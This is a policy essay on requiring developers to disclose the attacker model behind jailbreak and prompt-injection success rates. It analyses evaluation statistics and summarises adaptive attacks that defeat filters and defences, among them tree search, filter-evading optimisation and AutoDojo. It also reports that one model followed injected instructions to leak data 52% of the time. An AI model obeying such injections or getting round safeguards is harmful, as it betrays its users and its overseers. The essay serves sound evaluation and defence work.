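# Requiring AI safety claims to state the attacker they assume

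## What a safety figure measures and what an attacker model adds

Companies that build large language models test how well the models resist misuse. They publish many of the results as percentages in launch announcements and in system cards, the reports released with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Each percentage comes from a test in which an attacker, either a person or a program, tried to make the model misbehave. A stronger or weaker attacker would usually have produced a different percentage. Developers do not always describe the attacker, and whether regulators or standards bodies should require them to do so depends first on what the percentages measure.

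On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the safeguards on the model, which can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported the figure in Fortune the same day and calculated from it that Astra still complied with 8.5% of requests.

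Readers have to guess what that 8.5% means for a real intruder, because OpenAI left basic facts about the test out of its post. It did not state whether the test prompts were written with Astra in view or date from attacks on older models. Nor did it state whether, and how often, the attacker could rephrase and try again after a refusal, or whether the attacker had only a chat window or also controlled the instructions that a software developer gives the model. It also left out whether its separate misuse filters were running and who decided that a reply was a refusal. OpenAI deferred the details of its testing to the system card.

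OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives more detail. It separates tests that use a fixed set of adversarial prompts from tests in which the attacker reacts to the model's answers, and notes that OpenAI ran both without the classifiers that guard the model in production. The card also reports a second 8.5% figure, from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. It is Astra's estimated failure rate when a third party hides malicious instructions in material the model reads and gets 15 attempts per scenario. The two figures describe the same model but measure different things, and a reader who saw both in the same week could easily take one as confirmation of the other.

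Neither is the most recent information on OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that by November the company had seen regressions in jailbreak resistance in Astra's successors and had adjusted their refusal boundaries in response.

### Attackers, threats and judges

A jailbreak is input that a user, who is the attacker, uses to get a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. A prompt injection is an attack on the user by a third party, who plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file and hopes the model will read and follow them against the user's interests. OpenAI calls this "indirect" prompt injection. It uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the system's or developer's instructions, which overlaps with jailbreaking.

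The judge decides whether an attack succeeded. It may be an expert with a written policy, a program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that", or a second language model with scoring instructions.

An attacker model is the stated set of assumptions about the adversary's knowledge, adaptivity, resources and access. A threat model also covers what needs protecting, against which harms and under which conditions. For example, "a stranger with a chat window, a free afternoon and no inside knowledge" is an attacker model. To make it a threat model, one might add that the stranger wants working exploit code for a hospital network and that the developer's filters are on.

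### The attack success rate

Most published results on jailbreaks and injections are attack success rates or their complements, such as a refusal rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common definition, which in slightly different notation reads:

ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₜ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ)

Here n is the number of harmful goals in the test, qᵢ is the i-th goal, and yᵢₜ is the model's response to the t-th of K attempts at that goal. The judge J returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The "max" means that a goal counts as a success if any of its K attempts succeeds.

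The attack success rate is a share of goals, and it can differ greatly from the share of responses that were harmful. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 50 goals and gets exactly one harmful response on each of five of the goals, and none on the others. The attack success rate is 10%, although only 1% of the 500 responses were harmful.

The formula has symbols for the judge and the number of attempts, but none for the attacker's skill, what the attacker knew about the defence, or what the attacker could control. These factors affect the responses being counted, but the result doesn't show what they were.

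Even visible choices, such as how answers are judged, can greatly change a safety figure. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong, and gave them to three small open models. A judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. A language model that scored whether the answers were specific and convincing counted four, or 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 just translated the request back into English, which would not have helped a criminal but did not look like a refusal.

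### The rate and the quantity behind it

A test covers a few dozen or a few thousand prompts, but readers want to know how the system will hold up against people who were not in the test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains this gap with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% of patients on standard care. The higher survival rate describes only these patients. The claim that the treatment would do better among patients generally is an inference about a population that nobody observed, and calling the treatment "superior" adds a judgment, because side effects and cost might count too.

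If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, a larger sample would not have fixed the comparison, because the two rates estimate different things. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak studies often make an equivalent comparison, for example between one method's success rate over 392 responses per goal and another's over one response per goal.

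To pin down the quantity that a test is supposed to estimate, they define a probabilistic threat model with three components:

- a success criterion s, which fixes exactly which responses to a request count as undesirable;
- a distribution of goals 𝒟, which fixes what attackers ask for and how often;
- conditions C, which fix the constraints, resources and information under which the attack takes place.

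The true attack success probability, α, is then the chance that an attack meets criterion s when the goal is drawn at random from 𝒟 and the attacker works under C. Nobody can observe α directly, so the tester substitutes a judge for s and a finite list of prompts for 𝒟, and hopes that both are good substitutes.

The prompts used to test a model's safety may not all be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues and found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they considered one a clear breach of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly permissible. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that category and presented this as a failure to enforce the policy.

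Disputes over s also reach the news. When a researcher claimed to have broken the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable 5, the company replied, according to SecurityWeek, that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic was partly contesting what should count as a success, which further testing cannot settle.

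The attacker model is part of C, so changing the attacker changes α itself, whereas a poor judge or a small sample only makes the estimate of α less reliable. Two laboratories could measure the same model flawlessly and publish very different figures, both correct, if one used an attacker who gives up after a single refusal and the other used an attacker who has a week. Statistical error bars do not account for this difference. The 95% confidence intervals that OpenAI reports with its results on fixed jailbreak prompts cover chance variation within that test, but not a more skilled attacker.

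### How a judge's errors distort the figure

The judge is not part of the attacker model, but its mistakes can imitate a difference in safety. Two numbers describe them. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. With one attempt per goal, and with errors that don't depend on the particular goal, the rate that a tester should expect to observe is:

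expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems with the same true rate, α = 0.50. The judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on system A's outputs, compared with 0.90 and 0.30 on system B's.

System A: 0.76 × 0.50 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.46

System B: 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.60

System B looks much less safe, though the two are equally easy to attack. Exposing the problem requires the judge's true and false positive rates on each system, because its overall accuracy is 80% on both. Rearranging the formula gives α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which is 0.50 for both systems.

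The same arithmetic applies to the very low figures that developers report. If a judge wrongly flags 16% of harmless answers, even a system that never fails will score about 16%, so a published 2% implies that the judge raises very few false alarms. The judge could still miss most successful attacks. If it raised no false alarms but detected only a fifth of successful attacks, a true rate of 10% would be reported as 2%.

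In practice, judges do make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge put an attack's success at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%, reversing the models' ranking. When one version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader. A full description of the attacker would not have fixed the grading in either case.

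### Which figures assume an attacker

In a disclosure rule, a safety figure is a published number or countable statement about how well an AI system resists attack or misuse. Developers publish many other numbers under the heading of safety. The Astra examples below come from OpenAI's announcement and system card.

| Kind of figure | Example | Assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance | Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests | The user |
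| Injection resistance | Astra withstands 99.79% of indirect injections, averaged per query, in an internal test | A third party who plants text |
| Classifier catch rate | A filter flags a given share of attempts at misuse | Anyone trying to get past the filter |
| "None found" statement | Testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours | The testers |
| Factual accuracy | Share of Astra's answers that contain an error, on conversations that users had flagged | None |
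| Quality of health answers | Astra scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | None |

A universal jailbreak is one technique that defeats the safeguards across most or all requests in a prohibited area. A claim that nobody has found one contains no percentage, but it depends on the attacker just as much. A thousand hours of attempts by experienced specialists is better evidence than a thousand hours by volunteers. Anthropic made a looser claim of this type in its reply over Fable 5, where the attackers were whoever had happened to try. The company said that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

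Some figures are harder to classify because whether they imply an attacker depends on how they are used. OpenAI scored its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which classify text according to written policies, by how often they matched a fixed set of correct labels. That score measures ordinary accuracy as long as nobody wrote the texts to evade the models. When a developer offers such a score as evidence that a filter stops misuse, the claim implies an attacker who is trying to avoid detection.

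The heading under which a developer files a result doesn't reliably show whether the result involves an attacker. OpenAI's alignment tests for Astra include workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, where the model caused an unintended outcome 3.0% of the time under its default policy. No hostile person is involved, so the figure falls outside the definition. The same group of tests includes what is effectively a prompt injection test, though not labelled as one, in which a simulated message board contains instructions to leak private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did. Anthropic's published overall score for misaligned behaviour in its Mythos 5 model combines the model's own deception with its cooperation in a user's misuse, and only the misuse component needs an attacker.

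### The proposal

Developers have no common practice that a rule could copy. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and found that organisations differ in their protocols, threat models, numbers of attempts, judges and reporting conventions, which makes models hard to compare.

The proposal would require developers to state three things about the attacker with every published safety figure: whether it adapted to the defence, how many turns and attempts it had, and what it could see and control. A turn is one message and its reply, and an attempt is one complete try at a goal, however many turns it takes. Chouldechova and colleagues also want testers to define success precisely, check that the prompts are harmful, and report the judge's error rates for each system.

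The proposal has two versions. In the first, the developer may choose any attacker to test against but must disclose the attacker model. If OpenAI got its 91.5% by trying old prompts once each, it could still have published the figure, as long as it described the test next to it. In the second, before publishing a safety figure, the developer must also test against an attacker at least as strong as a minimum that a regulator or standards body would specify.

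## Whether the attacker adapts to the defence

In a static test, the tester runs a fixed set of attacks written without the defence in mind. An adaptive attacker learns how the defence works, or watches how it responds, and changes the attack to get past it. A defence that looks nearly perfect in a static test can be nearly useless against an adaptive attacker.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares the safeguards of commercial models for the research nonprofit FAR.AI. It distinguishes static from dynamic attacks by what the attacker observes, and "dynamic" here means the same as "adaptive". An attack is static if a language model rewrites a harmful request once and never sees the target's reply, and dynamic if it queries the target repeatedly and revises the request based on the replies. A conversation of several turns can still be static if the attacker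 sends scripted follow-ups regardless of what the target answers.

### From a fixed list to a skilled person

The weakest attacker in published tests replays a list of old attacks, which the developer may already have trained the model to refuse. A generic search program does better because it keeps trying variations until something works, though it uses no information about the particular defence. A tester can also tune the search to the defence, for instance by rewarding attempts that get past the filter guarding the model. Skilled people with time are usually stronger still, since they can use all of these tools and invent new attacks.

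Human and automated attackers follow much the same loop. They propose an attack, try it, score the result and revise. In automated versions, a second language model usually proposes the attacks.

An attacker can adapt with very little information. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built *AutoDojo*, an automated attacker that writes prompt injections for AI agents. It isn't told which defence the agent has, if any, and receives only the number of times each injection succeeded. It gets six rounds of revision per target. One defence it was tested against, PIGuard, is a classifier that removes sentences resembling injected instructions. PIGuard blocked every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. In one case the researchers traced, the attack got through because it looked like ordinary data and contained nothing that read as an instruction.

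Some defences held up much better. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from and stop untrusted text from triggering consequential actions, so rephrasing the text does little to help the attacker. CaMeL also made the agent worse at its ordinary work, and on four of the five models it did so more than any other defence. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split. An attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked replies before the user saw them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Adaptive testing can therefore separate defences that a static test would score about the same.

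### Twelve published defences

The best-known evidence is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

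Two of the 12 try to stop prompt injections only by changing the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The researchers report static success rates "as low as 1%" for these defences and adaptive rates above 95%. Their full results, from a search limited to 800 queries per scenario, are less uniform:

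| Model | No defence: static / adaptive | Spotlighting: static / adaptive | Prompt Sandwiching: static / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |

The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, which already resisted most of the static attacks without an added defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely improved on having no defence, even in the static test. GPT-5 Mini is the strongest case against relying on static figures. With no added defence, the static attacks succeeded in 0% of cases and the adaptive search in 75%.

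Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know what defences it had. Between them they beat every challenge, including all 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted. The program beat 69% of those. The best participant who tried all 29 beat 75%, and the other two who tried them all did worse than the program. Most submissions failed, and fewer than 1% worked against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting. A developer could truthfully report a success rate of either 100% or under 1% from this contest, depending on whether it counted scenarios beaten or submissions that worked.

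The study doesn't show that every kind of defence fails. The researchers left out CaMeL and similar designs because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. They also warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it. They wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not what resources an attacker would need.

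The average increase is smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which compares the best static attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Static figures therefore can't all be taken at face value, but multiplying them all by fifty would also be wrong.

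### Static and adaptive tests on 2026 models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports automated attacks on three Anthropic models, run at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful.

| Attack | What the attacker learns from the target | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
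|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates | Nothing | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | Nothing | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, up to three steps deep | The model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Counted per request, tree search is at least eight times as effective as the fixed disguises on Opus 4.8. The two rows show a factor of fifty because Franco tried six disguises on each request and divided by the number of tries, whereas a whole tree search counts as one try. The disguises produced 80 confirmed successes against Opus 4.8, so they succeeded on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%. The same calculation gives a factor of at least 23 for Fable 5.

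The middle row shows that static attacks can matter too. The persuasive rewrite gets no feedback, so it is static by FAR.AI's definition, but it did nearly as well as tree search against Fable 5.1. If Anthropic published a figure for that model and described the test only as "static", readers could not tell whether the attacker had used outdated ciphers or a method nearly as effective as tree search.

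With persuasion and tree search pooled, the success rates were 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, so the ranking doesn't follow the models' age. However, Franco used a different attacker model against Fable 5.1 and considers the direction of the change from Fable 5 better supported than its size. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attempts. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates on Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), and somewhat more often on Fable 5.1 (12.1%).

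The rates also depend on the judging rule. The June version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority vote of three judges and reported highest rates of 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5. None of these figures includes the effect of a production system's extra filters, which Franco expects would lower the rates.

An attacker's skill can change a result even when the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. Timm and colleagues built jailbreaks by combining 67 known techniques. A program made 1,000 jailbreaks from random combinations, and an experienced tester chose combinations for another 500 without tailoring them to either of the two models tested. The researchers counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological or cyber threats. Against SpaceXAI's Grok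 4.5, 6.3% of the random jailbreaks were universal, compared with 77% of the tester's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%.

Neither set produced a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with the 5.0% that tree search achieved on Fable 5, because tree search may find a different trick for each request, while a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests.

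### What "adaptive" has to specify

If developers had to state only whether the attacker was adaptive, their answers would mean different things, because researchers use the word differently. Franco calls TAP, a tree-search algorithm, adaptive. Nasr and colleagues cite TAP as a generic attack that is not adaptive when testers run it unmodified on a low budget. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses the word for attacks by someone who knows the defence. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026) applies it to benchmark prompts that a language model has reworded to sound innocent, in a way meant to exploit the defence's design.

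The label has given false comfort before. Researchers published many defences meant to protect image classifiers against pictures altered to make them misclassify. As Ma and colleagues recount, Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that many of these defences failed once someone adapted the attack to them. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more, whose designers had already used adaptive tests. Breaking defences has since become routine enough that *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a benchmark for language models working on their own.

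To be useful, a disclosure needs to cover what the attacker knew about the defence, what feedback they received, how much effort they put in, and whether the defence changed during the test.

An attacker's knowledge can greatly affect its success, even when effort is equal. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compares two searches with the same budget of 50 harmful prompts, 200 steps and 128 candidates per step. The generic search optimised only for the target model's compliance. The tuned search also optimised for a lower harm score from the filter, WildGuard-7B. The filter's accuracy was 99.7% against the generic search and 22.0% against the tuned one. Both searches could use the target model's internals (white-box access), so the result describes an attacker with more than black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs. The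 effect can also be smaller. Nasr and colleagues raised their success rate against the defence MELON from 76% to 95% by giving the attacker full knowledge of it. In *False Floors* (2026), an attacker that had to pick one template for a whole pool of models succeeded 70% of the time, and one that knew which model it faced succeeded 81%.

More feedback does not always help an attacker. When Ma and colleagues told their attacker why each attempt had failed and showed it PIGuard's internal scores, the attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. It focused on getting past the filter and wrote text that was worse at steering the agent. A regulator therefore can't assume that the test with the most feedback was the hardest, so the developer has to state what the attacker saw.

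An attacker's effort includes queries, working hours, money and skill. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes its test of a defence for AI agents fairly fully. The test covered 61 cases and allowed up to 200 queries per case, or 500 on one model to check that the low result did not depend on the limit. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures effort in dollars. It estimates that an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit would need to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either of the two strongest models, if one exists, and under $300 for either of the two weakest.

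Attackers with the same budget can get different results, because some attack programs are better than others. Ma and colleagues gave five black-box attack programs, their own and four earlier ones, the same number of tries against a defence called DataFilter. Their own succeeded 33.4% of the time, and the best of the others succeeded 5.7% of the time. The disclosure should name the program, its version and the model that drives it.

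If a developer changes the defence after attackers have adapted to it, the test is no longer adaptive. Suppose a developer hires adaptive testers, fixes the holes they find and reruns the same attacks. The second figure comes from a static test, even though adaptive attackers wrote every prompt in it. The researchers who tested WildGuard avoided this problem with their own defence, LADE, by optimising the attack again after they strengthened the defence. Smaller differences between versions of a defence also matter. *AttriGuard* used a setting with a stronger safety margin for its adaptive test, and readers need to know whether users get that setting. Ma and colleagues developed attacks on two defences while a cheaper model ran part of each defence, then scored the attacks against the full versions. They note that this probably understates what an attacker could do.

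A short scale could summarise the first two items, with the details beside it:

| Grade | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Replay a fixed list of existing attacks | The static attack on PIGuard |
| 1 | Prepare new attacks, but see no results | The FAR.AI tester's 500 jailbreaks |
| 2 | See results and revise, without knowing the defence | Ma and colleagues' six-round attacker |
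| 3 | See results and revise, knowing the defence | The 95% attack on MELON |
| 4 | Do all of this with skilled people, automated tools and a stated amount of time | The human testing that Nasr and colleagues urge on AI companies |

The grades describe the attacker's position, and a higher grade doesn't guarantee a higher success rate. The 500-person contest would be grade 2 because the participants did not know the defences, yet they succeeded more often than the automated search.

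A complete entry can be short, and a developer that had run the test would already have the information for it. For the 28.0% result against PIGuard, the entry could read: "Grade 2. The attacker knew the common types of defence but not which one was in use, and saw only the number of successes. It had six rounds per target, using AutoDojo with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The defence did not change during the test."

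### The attacker nobody tested

No test covers the strongest possible attacker, so a critic could argue that a grade would make weak evidence look official. Nasr and colleagues accept that tests have this limit, and think the most a tester can do is try hard to break a defence and fail. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how quickly a failed attack can lose its value as evidence. The original evaluation of Circuit Breakers, a method of training models to resist jailbreaks, included an attack on the model's internal representation of the text. Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to that attack and succeeded 100% of the time on both released models.

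This is a good reason to distrust low figures, but it is a stronger reason to distrust figures that don't state the attacker. A high success rate is informative whoever the attacker was, because someone has already achieved it. But a low rate is only as good as the attacker who failed, so readers can't judge it without knowing who that was. Schwinn and Geisler could improve on the earlier attack because they knew what it was.

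The objection is stronger against the version of the proposal that sets a minimum attacker. Adaptive tests are expensive, and Timm and colleagues left them out because searching against a live model is affordable for a handful of prompts but not for a sweep of their size. A six-round automated attack like AutoDojo's is a more realistic minimum, and other laboratories can repeat it. But if a regulator named one program, developers would train their models against it, and within a few releases passing would mean little more than passing a test with a fixed list. A minimum would have to specify what the attacker can know, see and spend, and let the tester choose the best attack available at the time.

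## How many turns and attempts the attacker gets

An attacker's budget is easiest to state as a number of tries, but people count tries in three ways. Suppose someone works up to asking a model for a phishing email over six messages in one conversation. That is six turns and one attempt. If the model refuses and they start again in new conversations, for ten conversations in all, they have made ten attempts. Beforehand, they may also have sent 5,000 queries to a different model to find a wording that works. These development queries appear in neither count, so a tester who used them could truthfully report that the attack succeeded on the first attempt.

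### How success grows with attempts

If every attempt at a goal has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A 1% chance per attempt becomes 9.6% over ten attempts and 63.4% over 100.

Published results don't follow this curve for long. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its announcement included a chart of prompt injection results at one, ten and 100 attempts. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, wrote out the values, which the formula overshoots:

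| Attempts | Formula with p = 4.7% | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The likely reason is that some goals are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has about a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the goals and no chance on the other 37%. The average success rate is then 4.7% after one attempt, 34.0% after ten and 63.0% after 100, which matches the published curve almost exactly. By the hundredth attempt, the attacker has succeeded on practically all of the easier goals, and further attempts on the others keep failing.

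Other mixtures fit about as well but imply very different success rates for attackers with more attempts. If each attempt on the hard 37% of goals had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, instead of none, the overall success rate at 100 attempts would rise by less than half a percentage point. At 10,000 attempts, it would be 86% instead of 63%.

A single-attempt figure is an even worse basis for extrapolation. If attempts are independent, an average success rate of 4.7% per attempt is compatible with any rate from 4.7% to 99.2% after 100 attempts. The rate stays at 4.7% if attacks always succeed on a few goals and never on the rest, and it reaches 99.2% if they are equally likely to succeed on every goal. An attacker who learns from failed attempts can do better still, because the chance of success then rises with each attempt.

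A number can also easily lose its context, as the three published figures did. They come from a Gray Swan benchmark, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* correctly reported, but VentureBeat presented them as results in coding environments from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 gives much lower figures for Shade in coding. With "extended thinking", which lets the model reason at length before acting, they were 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% within 200. Without it, they were 0.7% and 17.5%.

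Even with the same benchmark and number of attempts, the attack success rate depends on how attacks are graded and which ones are counted. The next system card, for Opus 4.6, gave Opus 4.5 a rate of 16.5% with 100 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By then Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors, and the figure included only injections planted by third parties.

### Successful attempts and broken scenarios

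The Opus 4.6 card breaks the results down by the kind of work the model is doing. In "computer use", the model operates ordinary programs through the screen. These are the results with extended thinking on:

| Environment | Extra safeguards | Average single attempt | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Off | 0.0% | 0.0% within 200 attempts |
| Computer use | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 attempts |
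| Computer use | On | 9.7% | 57.1% within 200 attempts |
| Browser use | Off | 0.29% | 2.06% within 10 attempts |

A persistent attacker gets nowhere in one environment and usually succeeds in another, against the same model with the same number of attempts.

The number of attempts is also a poor guide to the attacker's strength. In the original computer-use test, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking withstood all 200 attempts in every scenario. The test could therefore no longer track progress, so Anthropic had Gray Swan supply a stronger attacker. With 200 attempts as before, the new attacker succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios. Anthropic cautions that the scenarios are simplified and the attacker is optimised against Claude, and it expects lower rates in real use.

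Anthropic's results for Opus 5 and its system card for Fable 5.1 both give the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The last column below applies the constant-chance formula to the attempt rate. All four results are with extended thinking and without the extra filters that screen for injections.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Scenarios the formula predicts |
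|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Opus 5, browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at nearly the same rate per attempt in coding and computer use, but the attacker broke about a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the computer-use scenarios. The 0.54% rate in computer use amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in that one scenario. The two measures can also rank systems differently. In computer use, the older Opus 4.8 did slightly worse with extended thinking than without it by attempts (7.14% against 6.21% succeeded), but better by scenarios (7 of 14 broken against 9 of 14).

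A large number of attempts can also make a small test look big. The 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 covered only 14 scenarios, and a standard 95% confidence interval around 1 in 14 runs from under 1% to about 34%.

Readers can easily mistake an attempt rate for a scenario rate when the number of attempts appears next to it. A chart in Anthropic's post on prompt injection defences gives Opus 4.5 a rate of 1.4% in browser use, and the caption adds that an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. The 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, but a hurried reader could take it as the chance of success over 100 attempts. Each bar covers 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% is roughly 30 to 45 successes, which could all have been in one environment or spread over more than twenty.

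Comparisons between models need care for the same reason. Anthropic has retired the benchmark behind the 63.0% and replaced it with another from Gray Swan, Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI), which allows up to 15 attempts. Opus 5 scored 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Comparing that 2.0% with the 63.0% for Opus 4.5 would greatly exaggerate the improvement, since the earlier attacker had 100 attempts and used different attacks. Gray Swan has since added scenarios and attacks to IPI. On the larger version, Opus 5's score at 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, while Fable 5.1 scored 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% at ten and 1.0% at 15.

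Results can sometimes be compared even when the attacker got more attempts against one model than another. On the first version of IPI, a single attempt succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 Sol (3.1%) than 15 attempts did against Opus 5 (2.0%). More attempts can only help the attacker, so giving both models the same number would have widened the gap.

### 392 attempts against one

Researchers make the mistake too. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues' method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of the goals and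 GCG on 31%, so Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

For each goal, however, Generation Exploitation sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. GCG got one reply per goal. With 392 tries, an attack with a 1% chance of success per reply succeeds at least once 98% of the time, so the extra tries alone could account for a gap of this size. But GCG ran 500 search steps on each goal before producing its reply, while Generation Exploitation ran none. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would score GCG on the best of 392 strings from its search path.

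They then sent the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' study to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the same requests sent once, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries each. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, and some of the 160 requests were not really harmful. Still, most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60% on this model, which suggests that repeating the plain request would have worked better than using them.

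A related experiment supports the explanation for the flattened curve on Opus 4.5. On 100 other requests, raising the randomness left the average success rate of a single reply at around 20%, except at the highest settings. The success rate within 49 tries still rose. The extra randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests, but it gave a slight chance to many others that previously had almost none, and 49 tries are enough to exploit that.

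Chouldechova and colleagues want anyone who proposes a new jailbreak to show that it beats simply repeating the same prompt. They also mention a stronger baseline, the Best-of-N jailbreak, which makes a random change to the prompt before each try. Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.6 later used an attacker also called Best-of-N, which wrote ten different injections for each of 389 scenarios.

### Longer conversations

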